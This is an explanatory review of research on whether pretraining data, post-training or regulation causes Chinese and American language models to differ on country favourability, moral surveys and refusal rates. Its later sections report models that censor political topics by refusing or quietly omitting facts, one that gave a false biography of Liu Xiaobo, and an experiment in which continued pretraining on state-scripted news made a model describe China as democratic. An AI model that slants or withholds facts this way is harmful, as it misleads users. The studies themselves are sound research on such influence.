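# Whether training data, post-training or regulation causes national differences in language models' values

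## How a model acquires values, and why the causes are hard to separate

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions. Companies in the United States, China, France and a few other countries build such models, and the models sometimes give different answers about politics, countries and morals. A national value difference is a difference in measured answers that goes with the developer's country. Some researchers attribute these differences to the text a model first learned from, some to the developer's later fine-tuning, and some to the law the developer must obey. Others doubt that there is much to explain, because models from different countries seem to share most of their values. Nearly all the evidence concerns China and the United States.

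Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short stories about two named countries and had them pick the country that acted more justifiably. In one story, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace, the defenders shoot it down and kill the crew, and the two sides disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate or a navigation error. Averaged over many stories and opposing countries, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. Llama 3, from the American company Meta, leaned against China.

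At least three explanations fit Qwen's lean towards China. Alibaba may have trained Qwen on more Chinese text, including news, and Qwen may have learned the point of view in it. Alibaba's staff may have chosen training answers that favour China, on purpose or without noticing. Chinese law may also have led the company to favour such answers. Llama's lean needs explaining just as much, since there is no reason to treat the American model as neutral.

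### The steps of making a model

The developer first chooses a pretraining corpus, the large body of text the model will learn from. Most of it usually comes from copies of the public web, and developers discard much of what they collect. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts the usual filters into blacklists of web addresses, lists of forbidden words, and classifiers that score each document. Meta used an address blacklist for Llama 3. The developers of Gopher, an older model, used Google SafeSearch, a proprietary product that outsiders cannot inspect. These filters mostly target pornography and abuse, but they could remove political sites just as well.

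A country can influence a training corpus through the developer's choice of sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch-first collection whose makers preferred curated and moderated sources to Reddit or the general web crawl. Text shaped by a government can also enter a corpus without the developer choosing it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, in an open training corpus. Most of the matching documents were outside known government and news sites, so a developer who blocked official outlets would still have taken in much of the text.

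Pretraining comes next. It adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus. The result is a base model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, explains that a base model may simply continue the wording of a prompt when a user expected an answer. Engineers decide the proportions of languages and sources at this step, but nobody writes political answers for the model.

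Many developers now add mid-training, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a bridge between pretraining and post-training. Mid-training data are more specialised than pretraining data, with more mathematics and code. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), they often include instructions and replies, and there are fewer of them than in pretraining but more than in post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one model family, calls the model a base only after mid-training and an extension to longer documents. A published base model may therefore already have been trained on assistant-style text. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also notes that Alibaba used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data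 of Qwen2.5 and to write some of it.

Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers. It turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, the version most people use. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects pairs of an instruction *x* and a good response *y*, and trains the model to make those responses likely by minimising the average of −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to *y* after reading *x*. Whoever writes or selects the responses directly influences the model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama base model on two popular datasets and asked the resulting models about immigration. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Alpaca, a synthetic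 set of everyday tasks, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. The researchers suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, whose cautious replies are part of WildChat.

A foreign model can influence another model's values in the same way. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that students acquired a teacher's preferences even when the distillation data contained no opinion questions. The teachers were Llama models, and one student was a Qwen base model.

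Preference training usually follows. Human raters, or another model, compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model towards the chosen one. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference datasets do little to change the values that fine-tuning has set, because the chosen and rejected responses mostly express the same stance, though one algorithm still raised support on climate change by 0.27. When they deliberately built pairs that differed in stance, the values changed. The choice of raters can therefore matter if their preferences divide along political lines. Liu, Xu and colleagues mixed the majority answers of opposed American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions. On questions that the training data covered, every sequence of methods they tried produced a model more lopsided than its data. They did not test national groups,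 but a team of raters from one country could plausibly have a similar effect.

Safety training teaches the model which requests to decline. Policy staff and lawyers have more say in this step than in any earlier one, because someone has to turn general rules about harmful or illegal content into examples.

Serving filters come last. They are software around the deployed model that blocks or replaces text without changing the weights. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that some prompts made Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, suggest a change of topic and then wipe the conversation. A filter like that affects only the provider's own service, while restrictions in the weights remain in every downloaded copy. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction but acknowledges that its own experiments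 cannot separate the two.

### Three kinds of measured value

Studies use the word "values" for at least three different measurements.

Some studies give models moral surveys written for people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate 36 statements from 1 to 5, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". It also used 19 items from the World Values Survey, which ask how justifiable acts such as divorce or euthanasia are. The study then compared each model's pattern of ratings with the patterns of Chinese and American respondents.

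Other studies measure favourability towards a country or its government. Bladon and Bent's country favourability is a log-odds score, log P(A) − log P(B), where A and B are the two countries the model chooses between. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the favoured country, and +3 means about 20 to 1. They ran each story with the countries in both orders and also asked which side acted *less* justifiably, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. The score means little unless the model puts most of its probability on the permitted answers. This share is called the answer-token probability. Waight and colleagues instead asked questions such as whether China is an autocracy, and compared how favourable the free-text answers were.

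The third measurement is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. A low refusal rate does not guarantee full or accurate answers. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish hard censorship (refusals and error messages) from soft censorship (leaving out or playing down key facts). In 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, they usually found one or the other and rarely both, so counting only refusals would miss much of the censorship they observed.

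A result on one of these measures need not carry over to another. All three kinds of study included models from the company Baichuan. They refused more of Pan and Xu's questions than any other model. On Bladon and Bent's stories, a Baichuan model scored +0.17, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. On the moral surveys, a Baichuan model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, as did the other nineteen models that Haslett and colleagues tested. The studies used different versions, so this comparison is only an illustration, but the results don't contradict each other. A developer can teach a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen without changing its view of divorce. Similarly, a serving filter can raise the refusal rate without affecting the other two measures.

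One measure can also interfere with another. Five of the twenty models Haslett and colleagues tested, three American and two Chinese, refused to answer some survey items, such as the one on abortion, on all 20 attempts, so part of the analysis does not include them.

### Where regulation enters

A statute can affect a model only if someone at the company drops a data source, writes different training answers or installs a filter. Each of these belongs to a step already described, so regulation is not a separate ingredient beside training data and post-training, though people often list it as one.

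The Chinese rules on generative AI affect all of these steps, since they cover the lawfulness of training data and the screening and retraining of models. According to the Chinese internet regulator's account of a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web text, which is a change to the corpus. 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content, which seems to be work on filters. An outside researcher would therefore see the same campaign as a data effect in one company and a filter effect in the other two.

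States also influence models that they do not regulate. Waight and colleagues distinguish direct control over a developer from control over the media, which changes the web text that developers everywhere collect. Censorship also removes some of that text. Pan and Xu point out that accounts of protests are largely missing from Chinese-language text after decades of deletion, so a model may contain little information about an event even if nobody trained it to avoid the subject. Developers also change their models' behaviour when no law requires it. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change to its chatbot Grok that had steered it towards one political topic, and that Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones.

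Country of origin is therefore a poor proxy for any single cause. Liu, Yu and colleagues write that it combines regulation with training data, architecture and the developer's choices in post-training. Pan and Xu add the money and expertise available to companies, and the market, because companies build for the users they expect to have. The staff who write and rate the answers usually differ by country too. Comparing ten Chinese models with ten American ones varies all these factors at once, and adding more models of each kind does not separate them.

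### Splitting a gap into two parts

A little arithmetic gets part of the way. Let *B* be the score of a base model on some measure, and *I* the score of the instruction-tuned model that the same developer made from it. The post-training shift is *S* = *I* − *B*. For any two developers, 1 and 2,

*I*₁ − *I*₂ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂) + (*S*₁ − *S*₂).

The left side is the gap that users encounter. The first bracket is the gap between the two base models, and the second is the difference between the changes post-training made to each. The equation holds by definition.

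Under English prompts, Bladon and Bent's country favourability scores for China were higher after post-training than in the base model for Qwen 2.5 (from −0.15 to +2.91), Baichuan 2 (from −0.25 to +0.17) and Zhipu AI's GLM 4 (from −1.47 to −0.10), but lower for 01.AI's Yi 1.5 (from −0.47 to −0.72).

| Pair | Gap between instruction-tuned models | Gap between base models | Difference between shifts |
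| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 and Baichuan 2 | 2.74 | 0.10 | 2.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 and Yi 1.5 | 3.63 | 0.32 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 and GLM 4 | 3.01 | 1.32 | 1.69 |

All four developers are Chinese, so none of these gaps is a difference between countries. Two companies under the same law produced models 3.6 log-odds apart, so anyone who compared a single Chinese model with a single American one could easily mistake a difference between companies for a national one. In the first two rows, nearly the whole gap arises in post-training. In the GLM row, the base models account for over 40% of the gap, although Bladon and Bent suspect that the published GLM base had already been trained on some instruction data.

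The identity shows where in the pipeline a gap arises, but not why. A gap between base models could come from a law on data collection, a censored web, or an engineer's preference for certain sources. A difference between shifts could come from a legal order, the raters' opinions, or a teacher model from another developer. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell which part of post-training was responsible, or whether any developer intended the result.

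The same post-training data can move two base models differently, so the shift does not measure the effect of the data alone. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with 90% survival to one with 10% mortality. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. They conclude that pretraining creates latent biases, which fine-tuning then brings out or alters. It is unclear how far this applies to national differences, because the study tested cognitive biases rather than attitudes to China, for example, and the immigration answers in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment followed the fine-tuning data fairly closely.

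For a hosted chatbot, the equation also needs a term for the difference between the two providers' serving filters, which nobody outside the companies can measure directly.

Researchers have used five comparisons to get further than a plain contrast between countries:

- A matched pair sets a base model beside the instruction-tuned model that the same developer made from it, and so measures the shift.
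- In continued pretraining, researchers train an existing model further on chosen documents, such as state-scripted news, and see whether its answers change.
- A change of prompt language puts the same question to the same model in, say, English and Chinese.
- A derivative model, which one developer makes by further training another developer's released model, shows what survives when the base comes from one country and the later training from another.
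- Changing one detail of a request, for example whether a protest takes place in China or in an invented country, tests what sets off a refusal while the model stays the same.

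## The case that post-training produces the differences

If a company's base model is roughly neutral about China but its instruction-tuned model is not, the preference probably arose after pretraining. Bladon and Bent made this comparison for seven companies and concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Their evidence is strong for one model, Qwen 2.5, but much weaker for a general rule about companies and their home countries.

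They needed developers that had released both models in a matched pair, each small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card (7 to 9 billion parameters). Three of the seven families are Western: Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 4 8B. The other four are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 9B and Zhipu AI's GLM 4 9B.

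### From a story to a score

The study uses 79 short stories of 13 types, including border skirmishes, cyber attacks, trade coercion and espionage. Each story is a template with blanks for two countries. In the story of the downed military aircraft, for instance, country A is the intruder and country B the defender. Bladon and Bent filled the blanks with all 28 possible pairs of eight countries (China, the United States, Japan, France, Australia, Canada, Indonesia and Venezuela). Each type has one version in which the first-named country is the aggressor and another in which it is the defender.

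The model must choose A or B to indicate which country acted more justifiably. In the main test, the researchers read the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens instead of having it write an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is A and Canada is B, and the model assigns 0.80 to A and 0.18 to B. The answer-token probability is 0.98, and China's score is log(0.80/0.18) = 1.49. The researchers then swap the countries. If the model now assigns 0.40 to A and 0.58 to B, China's score is log(0.58/0.40) = 0.37. The average is 0.93, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in China's favour. If the model had only a preference for the letter A, China would score 1.49 in one order and −1.49 in the other, for an average of zero.

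A model that really prefers China should score above zero on this question and below zero when asked which country acted *less* justifiably. Bladon and Bent kept only the stories where the sign flipped in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of fourteen models and three prompt languages. Only 31 of the 79 stories passed. Because the filter depends on the models' own answers, it could favour stories that bring out strong preferences. But the exact threshold doesn't seem to matter much. At 50%, 75 stories remain and every effect keeps its direction. At 90%, 18 remain, and Qwen scores −0.13 before post-training and +3.05 after, close to the main result.

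A fifth Chinese developer, DeepSeek, was excluded for the same reason. The base model in its 7-billion-parameter pair tended to pick the same country on both questions, so its answers probably depended on wording or position. The instruction-tuned version was also too inconsistent to use.

### What changed in each family

These are the China favourability scores under English prompts. The approximate values for Llama and Gemma follow from the ranges and averages that Bladon and Bent report.

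| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Shift | Answer-token probability after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B (France) | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B (US) | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 8B (US) | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 | at least 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (China) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | 0.99 |
| GLM 4 9B (China) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | 0.99 |
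| Baichuan 2 7B (China) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | 1.00 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (China) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | 1.00 |

Qwen changes by far the most. Its base score is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its final score corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 for China. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in the odds, but the score's shift of 3.06 multiplies the odds by about 21, because the base model leaned very slightly away from China.

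Post-training also made most of the models favor some countries over others more strongly. The spread of a model's preferences across the eight countries grew in every family except GLM, and in Qwen it rose from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points.

Six of the seven shifts go in the direction the developer's country would suggest, towards China for Chinese companies and away from China for Western ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if each shift were a coin toss, six or more would match with probability 8/128, which gives p = 0.125 in a two-sided test. A t-test, which also accounts for the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032. Both tests include GLM, although Bladon and Bent exclude its base model from their claim that base models are nearly neutral, because they suspect it had already been trained on instruction data. Without GLM, the t-test gives p ≈ 0.07.

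The count also depends on how the answers are scored. Yi's instruction-tuned model often starts its answer with a bracket, as in "(A)", so the first scoring method, which counted only plain letters, missed much of its answer. That method gave −0.22, a small move towards China. When Bladon and Bent put the bracket into the prompt, the score became −0.72, a small move away. Under the first method, all seven companies would have followed the pattern and the coin-toss test would have given p = 0.016. Bladon and Bent deserve credit for making a correction that weakened their own result, but the pattern needs to be tested on more than seven companies, because this one scoring change moves the p-value across the usual threshold of 0.05.

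A Western model can become less favourable towards China without becoming more favourable towards its home country. Under English prompts, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, a French model, scores −1.46 on favourability towards France.

### What this means for "Chinese models"

Qwen and Yi differ by 3.63 log-odds after post-training, but their base models differ by only 0.32, as the earlier table of Chinese pairs showed. An explanation that applies equally to every Chinese developer cannot account for the remaining 3.31. Either Alibaba and 01.AI post-trained their models differently, or similar post-training affected the two base models very differently.

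On this measure Yi is much closer to Meta's Llama (0.24 apart) than to Qwen.

The four Chinese instruction-tuned models average +0.57 and the three Western ones −1.58, a gap of about 2.1. The Chinese base models average about −0.6 and the Western ones about −0.4, so before post-training the Chinese models were, if anything, slightly less favourable to China. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the whole national gap in this sample arises in post-training. But the Chinese average depends heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which strongly favours China. Without Qwen, it falls to −0.22, just below neutral, and the gap shrinks to about 1.4.

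The results also depend on which country China is in conflict with. Qwen's preference for China is strongest against Japan (+4.39), the United States (+4.34) and France (+4.24), and much weaker against Venezuela (+1.11) and Indonesia (+0.78). Yi clearly prefers China only to the United States (+1.43), and it prefers Canada to China by 1.80. Baichuan favours China only over Venezuela and Indonesia. A study that used only conflicts between China and the United States would therefore find that Qwen and Yi both favour China.

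Qwen's average lean is almost the same on politically charged conflicts (sovereignty, internal affairs, technology and nuclear disputes), at +3.10, as on the rest, at +3.09. The charged types vary widely, though, from +0.54 for technology disputes to +4.95 for sovereignty. A lean this broad would be surprising if Alibaba had simply trained Qwen to defend official positions on a few sensitive subjects.

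### Does the preference survive other ways of asking?

To reduce refusals, Bladon and Bent prefaced the instruction-tuned models' prompts with a sentence acknowledging that both sides had a point and asking for a choice anyway. The base models' prompts did not include it. Because this difference could have produced the shift, they tested removing the sentence from the instruction-tuned models' prompts and, separately, adding it to the base models' prompts. Qwen's shift stayed between 3.20 and 3.35, and Mistral's between −2.58 and −2.27. They also reworded the question in three ways, such as asking who was in the right. This changed the scores by up to about 30% but never reversed one.

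These checks cover only Qwen and Mistral, which have the two largest shifts. A change of 0.3 is trivial compared with Qwen's shift, but it is larger than Yi's entire shift and amounts to most of Baichuan's. The small shifts are therefore much less certain.

To test whether the models were instead recalling facts about what real countries have done, Bladon and Bent invented eight countries, some with names that suggest a language. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest, at +0.88, and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, at −1.03. Mistral put Bretherland first and Zhaodong well below neutral. So the sound of a name is enough to produce some preference. The scores are much smaller than those for real countries, so knowledge about the real China may matter too.

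Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference for China but did not remove it. Its score moved from +3.09 to +1.37 on the "more justifiably" question, and from −3.11 to −1.99 on the opposite one. Bladon and Bent write that more than half of the preference remained, which is true of the two questions averaged. On the first question, only 44% remained, which still leaves odds of about 4 to 1 for China.

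In the check closest to ordinary use, each of the seven models wrote 60 answers, giving one or two sentences of reasoning and then a final letter. The researchers recorded the chosen letter and the log-odds at the moment of choosing. The log-odds had the same sign as in the main test for every model except Baichuan, which was near zero both times. But Qwen's dropped from +2.91 to +0.84 (odds of about 2.3 to 1), and its choices were almost evenly split, averaging +0.03 on a scale from −1 (always against China) to +1 (always for it). This was because Qwen tended to choose whichever country was B and then write a justification for it, so its choices cancelled out when the countries swapped places. Someone reading Qwen's answers would have seen very little favouritism towards China.

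Other models' scores became more extreme when the models explained their answers. Gemma's went from −1.01 to −4.65 and GLM's from −0.10 to −2.47. Bladon and Bent did not test the base models this way, so it is unclear whether Zhipu's post-training moved GLM towards China in written answers as it did in the forced choice.

### What the pairs leave open

The sample has only seven families, all the models are small, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The large models behind commercial chatbots may behave differently. The design also limits the topics, because every story has to make sense with either country in either role. This rules out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. A Chinese developer would probably be most careful about these subjects, so Baichuan's near-neutral score on airspace and trade disputes is not evidence of how it handles them.

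In arguing against the corpus explanation, Bladon and Bent also assume, without citing a source, that Alibaba trained the Qwen base model primarily on Chinese-language text. If the corpus was mostly English, a neutral base model would be much less surprising, although the jump to +2.91 would still need explaining. A forced-choice test may also miss preferences that a base model has, in which case post-training would have exposed a preference rather than created it.

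The study also does not identify a motive. Qwen's preference could be a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness or caution, on examples that happened to express a point of view. Bladon and Bent add that companies disclose too little for anyone to work out which stage of post-training was responsible.

### Which stage of post-training moves values

Researchers can learn more about what each training stage does by training models themselves, or by using OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. None of this work measures attitudes to countries, so it can only suggest where a shift like Qwen's might come from.

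Bhatia and colleagues tracked the opinions expressed by two Llama 3 base models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen 3 base models (4 and 8 billion) as they were trained. At each checkpoint, they collected five answers to each of 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. A model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities across its answers, and the drift is the value at the end of a training stage minus the value at the start.

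Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' answers early in training, towards the stances most common in the data. When the smaller Llama model trained on the WildChat conversations, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations that the researchers sampled were neutral, and most of those were refusals. Models trained on Alpaca became more supportive, and 67% of the relevant examples in that dataset were supportive. This is consistent with the idea that national differences could arise by accident. If the people or models that write a company's example answers share a view of some country, the company's model could pick it up quickly.

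Preference training works differently. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, the developer has a chosen response *y*₊ and a rejected response *y*₋ for each prompt *x*, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the contrast between the two responses, pairs that agree in stance do little to change the model's values. DPO on UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset, moved none of the three stances on immigration by more than 0.12.

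Bhatia and colleagues then generated two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. Training on these pairs with DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when they labeled the supportive response as preferred, and raised opposition by 0.46 when they reversed the labels. On abortion, opposition rose by 0.90.

The choice of algorithm mattered too. Another method, SimPO, raised support for immigration by only 0.15 on the same data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, left support unchanged. But PPO does not reliably have this effect. In the appendix, opposition to immigration rose by 0.37 under PPO in a model that had first trained on Alpaca. That figure may be wrong, because the appendix prints identical drift figures for a Llama and a Qwen model, and one set is probably a misprint.

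Some evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning dominates in large commercial models as well. In an informal research update, a team at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the production models. The two versions of each model were very similar on tests of refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on programming tasks. The team does not claim that this holds for other developers. If it did hold for Chinese developers, supervised fine-tuning would be the first place to look for differences in refusal rates.

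Nguyen (2026) gives a counterexample in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*. In his test, a user announces that a coin toss will decide between a harmless and a harmful request, and the text breaks off just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability. Most base models roughly did, while most instruction-tuned models gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the harmless request. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this bias was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared with DPO. In a sister model trained for step-by-step reasoning, it did not appear at any stage. The first model's DPO data ranked chat responses, while the second's ranked the quality of reasoning. Nguyen therefore suspects that the content of the preference data caused the bias, not DPO as such, which agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' results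 with opposed pairs. To find where a national difference arises, one would need to know what a company's training pairs contain, not only which training stages it used.

Other studies of OLMo 3 give pretraining a larger role. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly, and looked for favourite answers, which a model gave more than 65% of the time. The base model had a favourite on 17.8% of 4,442 prompts. The figure rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They then placed each question in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Favourites that persisted across these situations were almost as common in the base model (9.8% of prompts) as in the final one (12.6%). Nearly all the increase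 came from favourites that disappeared when the situation changed.

If country preferences worked like this, a preference as robust as Qwen's would most likely come from pretraining, since it appears across many kinds of conflict and persists after rewording. But Bladon and Bent's base model does not show it. Either Alibaba's post-training was unusually effective at teaching a broad preference, or the forced-choice test missed one that was already there. Preferences about butterflies are, however, weak evidence about preferences in military conflicts.

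Political opinions are a closer comparison. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, covering eight policy issues including migration, welfare and the environment. They sampled 2,160 answers to each statement, varying the wording. The OLMo 3 base model leaned in the same direction as the later versions, for instance towards more welfare spending and environmental protection, but less strongly. They also classified samples of the training documents and compared the stances in them with the model's. Across the eight issues, the base model's stances had a correlation of 0.91 with those in the last part of its pretraining data, and the fine-tuned model's had a correlation of 0.96 with those in its fine-tuning data.

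These correlations don't show which dataset caused the opinions, because the pretraining and post-training data lean the same way on every issue. The base model's lean is more informative, since that model had not yet been trained on the post-training data. For these opinions, post-training seems to have strengthened a tendency that pretraining had already produced. But the study covers only English data and could follow the training stages of only one model family. Its policy issues include openness in foreign policy, but Ceron and colleagues did not test whether a base model also acquires a preference between countries from its pretraining data.

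## The case that the training corpus produces the differences

Ceron and colleagues' results for OLMo 3 suggest that a base model can acquire political leanings from its pretraining data. If so, a government that controls its country's press may be able to influence language models without any power over the companies that build them. Waight and colleagues make this argument and test it in six studies.

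The argument starts with state control of the news. Other websites copy official articles, and developers collect the copies along with the rest of the web. A model trained on the copies learns how they describe the country's leaders and institutions, and its users then read that description without knowing where it came from. This can happen without anyone in the government considering language models, although Waight and colleagues worry that governments now have a reason to consider them.

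Three of the six studies test this chain on Chinese state media, and the other three compare answers across prompt languages.

### State text in an open corpus

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about their training data, so Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset built from the Common Crawl archive of web pages. They compared its Chinese documents with two collections of state-coordinated media: news articles that the state had scripted, and state-curated articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app.

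The comparison used runs of five consecutive words. An eight-word sentence contains four such runs (words 1 to 5, 2 to 6, and so on). Two journalists who write independently about the same meeting will share a few runs by chance, but a page that copies an official article will share most of that article's runs. A document with enough overlap counted as a match.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. That is about 41 times the number of documents in Chinese Wikipedia, which Waight and colleagues use for comparison because developers commonly train on it. Among documents that name Chinese political leaders or institutions, the share that matched was higher, between 3.28% and 23.98% depending on the name.

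The higher range is probably more relevant. When a model answers a question about Xi Jinping, it relies mostly on text about him, and the millions of Chinese pages about recipes or football matter little. But the matching is least reliable for political documents. Official titles and the names of party bodies are long and fixed, so an independent report, or a critic who quotes a speech at length, can share many five-word runs with state media. The method also misses articles that paraphrase the official line.

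### What commercial models have memorised

CulturaX shows what text a developer could easily have collected. Waight and colleagues tested what commercial models had memorised to find out whether they had learned from such text. They used LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most informative predictors, to select the 1,000 phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 phrases typical of CulturaX in general. They then gave each model the first half of each phrase and checked whether it produced the second half almost exactly.

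According to the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate …* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the models were Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the state-media phrases. Waight and colleagues report that this was at least as high as the rate for general web phrases.

Ten per cent is a high success rate. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the expected rate near zero for a model that had never seen such text. For example, if the missing half of a phrase is ten characters long and the model has a 0.5 probability of guessing each character correctly, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

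That calculation depends on how predictable the phrase is. If the model can guess each character with a probability of 0.8, it completes the phrase 11% of the time without having memorised it. *Hubble* (2025), which introduced a set of open models for studying memorisation, notes that in a finished model it is hard to tell whether a sentence was memorised because it was simple or because the training data repeated it. Chinese state media are full of stock phrases, so both explanations are likely here.

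This may not matter much for the argument about exposure. A model can only predict party formulas if it was trained on a good deal of text that uses them. The completion rates are therefore reasonable evidence that the American models learned from state-coordinated language, but poor evidence of how much of it the training data contained, or whether it came from official articles, reposts or critics quoting them. The rates were substantially higher when the team repeated the test on newer models, but larger models generally memorise more, so the newer corpora need not contain more state media.

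Neither test shows that the text changes a model's opinions, because a model could complete a slogan perfectly and still describe Chinese politics as an English-language textbook would.

### Adding state media to a model

Waight and colleagues could not retrain a commercial model, so they used continued pretraining on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Osmonbekov reports that they chose it because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They made three versions of the model and trained each on a different kind of Chinese text:

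- news that the state had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX

The researchers saved each version at ten points, from 6,400 documents to 64,000, and gave each saved copy the same English instruction training. The comparison model had the same instruction training but no additional pretraining. All the models then answered the same questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. For each question, GPT-4o was shown one answer from each of two models, in random order, and judged which was more favourable to China. If the additional documents had no effect, each model's answer would be judged more favourable about half the time.

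After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web text had the smallest.

When asked whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as democratic and, as Osmonbekov reports, used the Communist Party's concept of "people's democracy". It had apparently learned the state's definition of democracy as well as the state's opinion. Waight and colleagues also included a replication with Llama 3.1, a newer Meta model, in the supplement to their article.

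The 80% figure measures how often one answer is more favourable than the other, but not by how much. If additional training made every answer very slightly more favourable to the government, and the judge noticed each time, the figure would be 100%. It therefore cannot be compared with Bladon and Bent's log-odds.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the team's companion site, notes that all three corpora made the answers more favourable, including the ordinary web text. Part of the reason may be that CulturaX contains state media itself. At the average match rate, a sample of 6,400 documents would include about 105 matches. Chinese websites also operate under censorship, so pages with no trace of official wording may still avoid criticism. Alternatively, the model may have become better at writing Chinese, and fluent answers may have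 sounded more favourable to the judge. Whatever the reason, the effect specific to scripted news is the difference between the scripted-news and web-text models, which is smaller than the difference between 50% and 80%.

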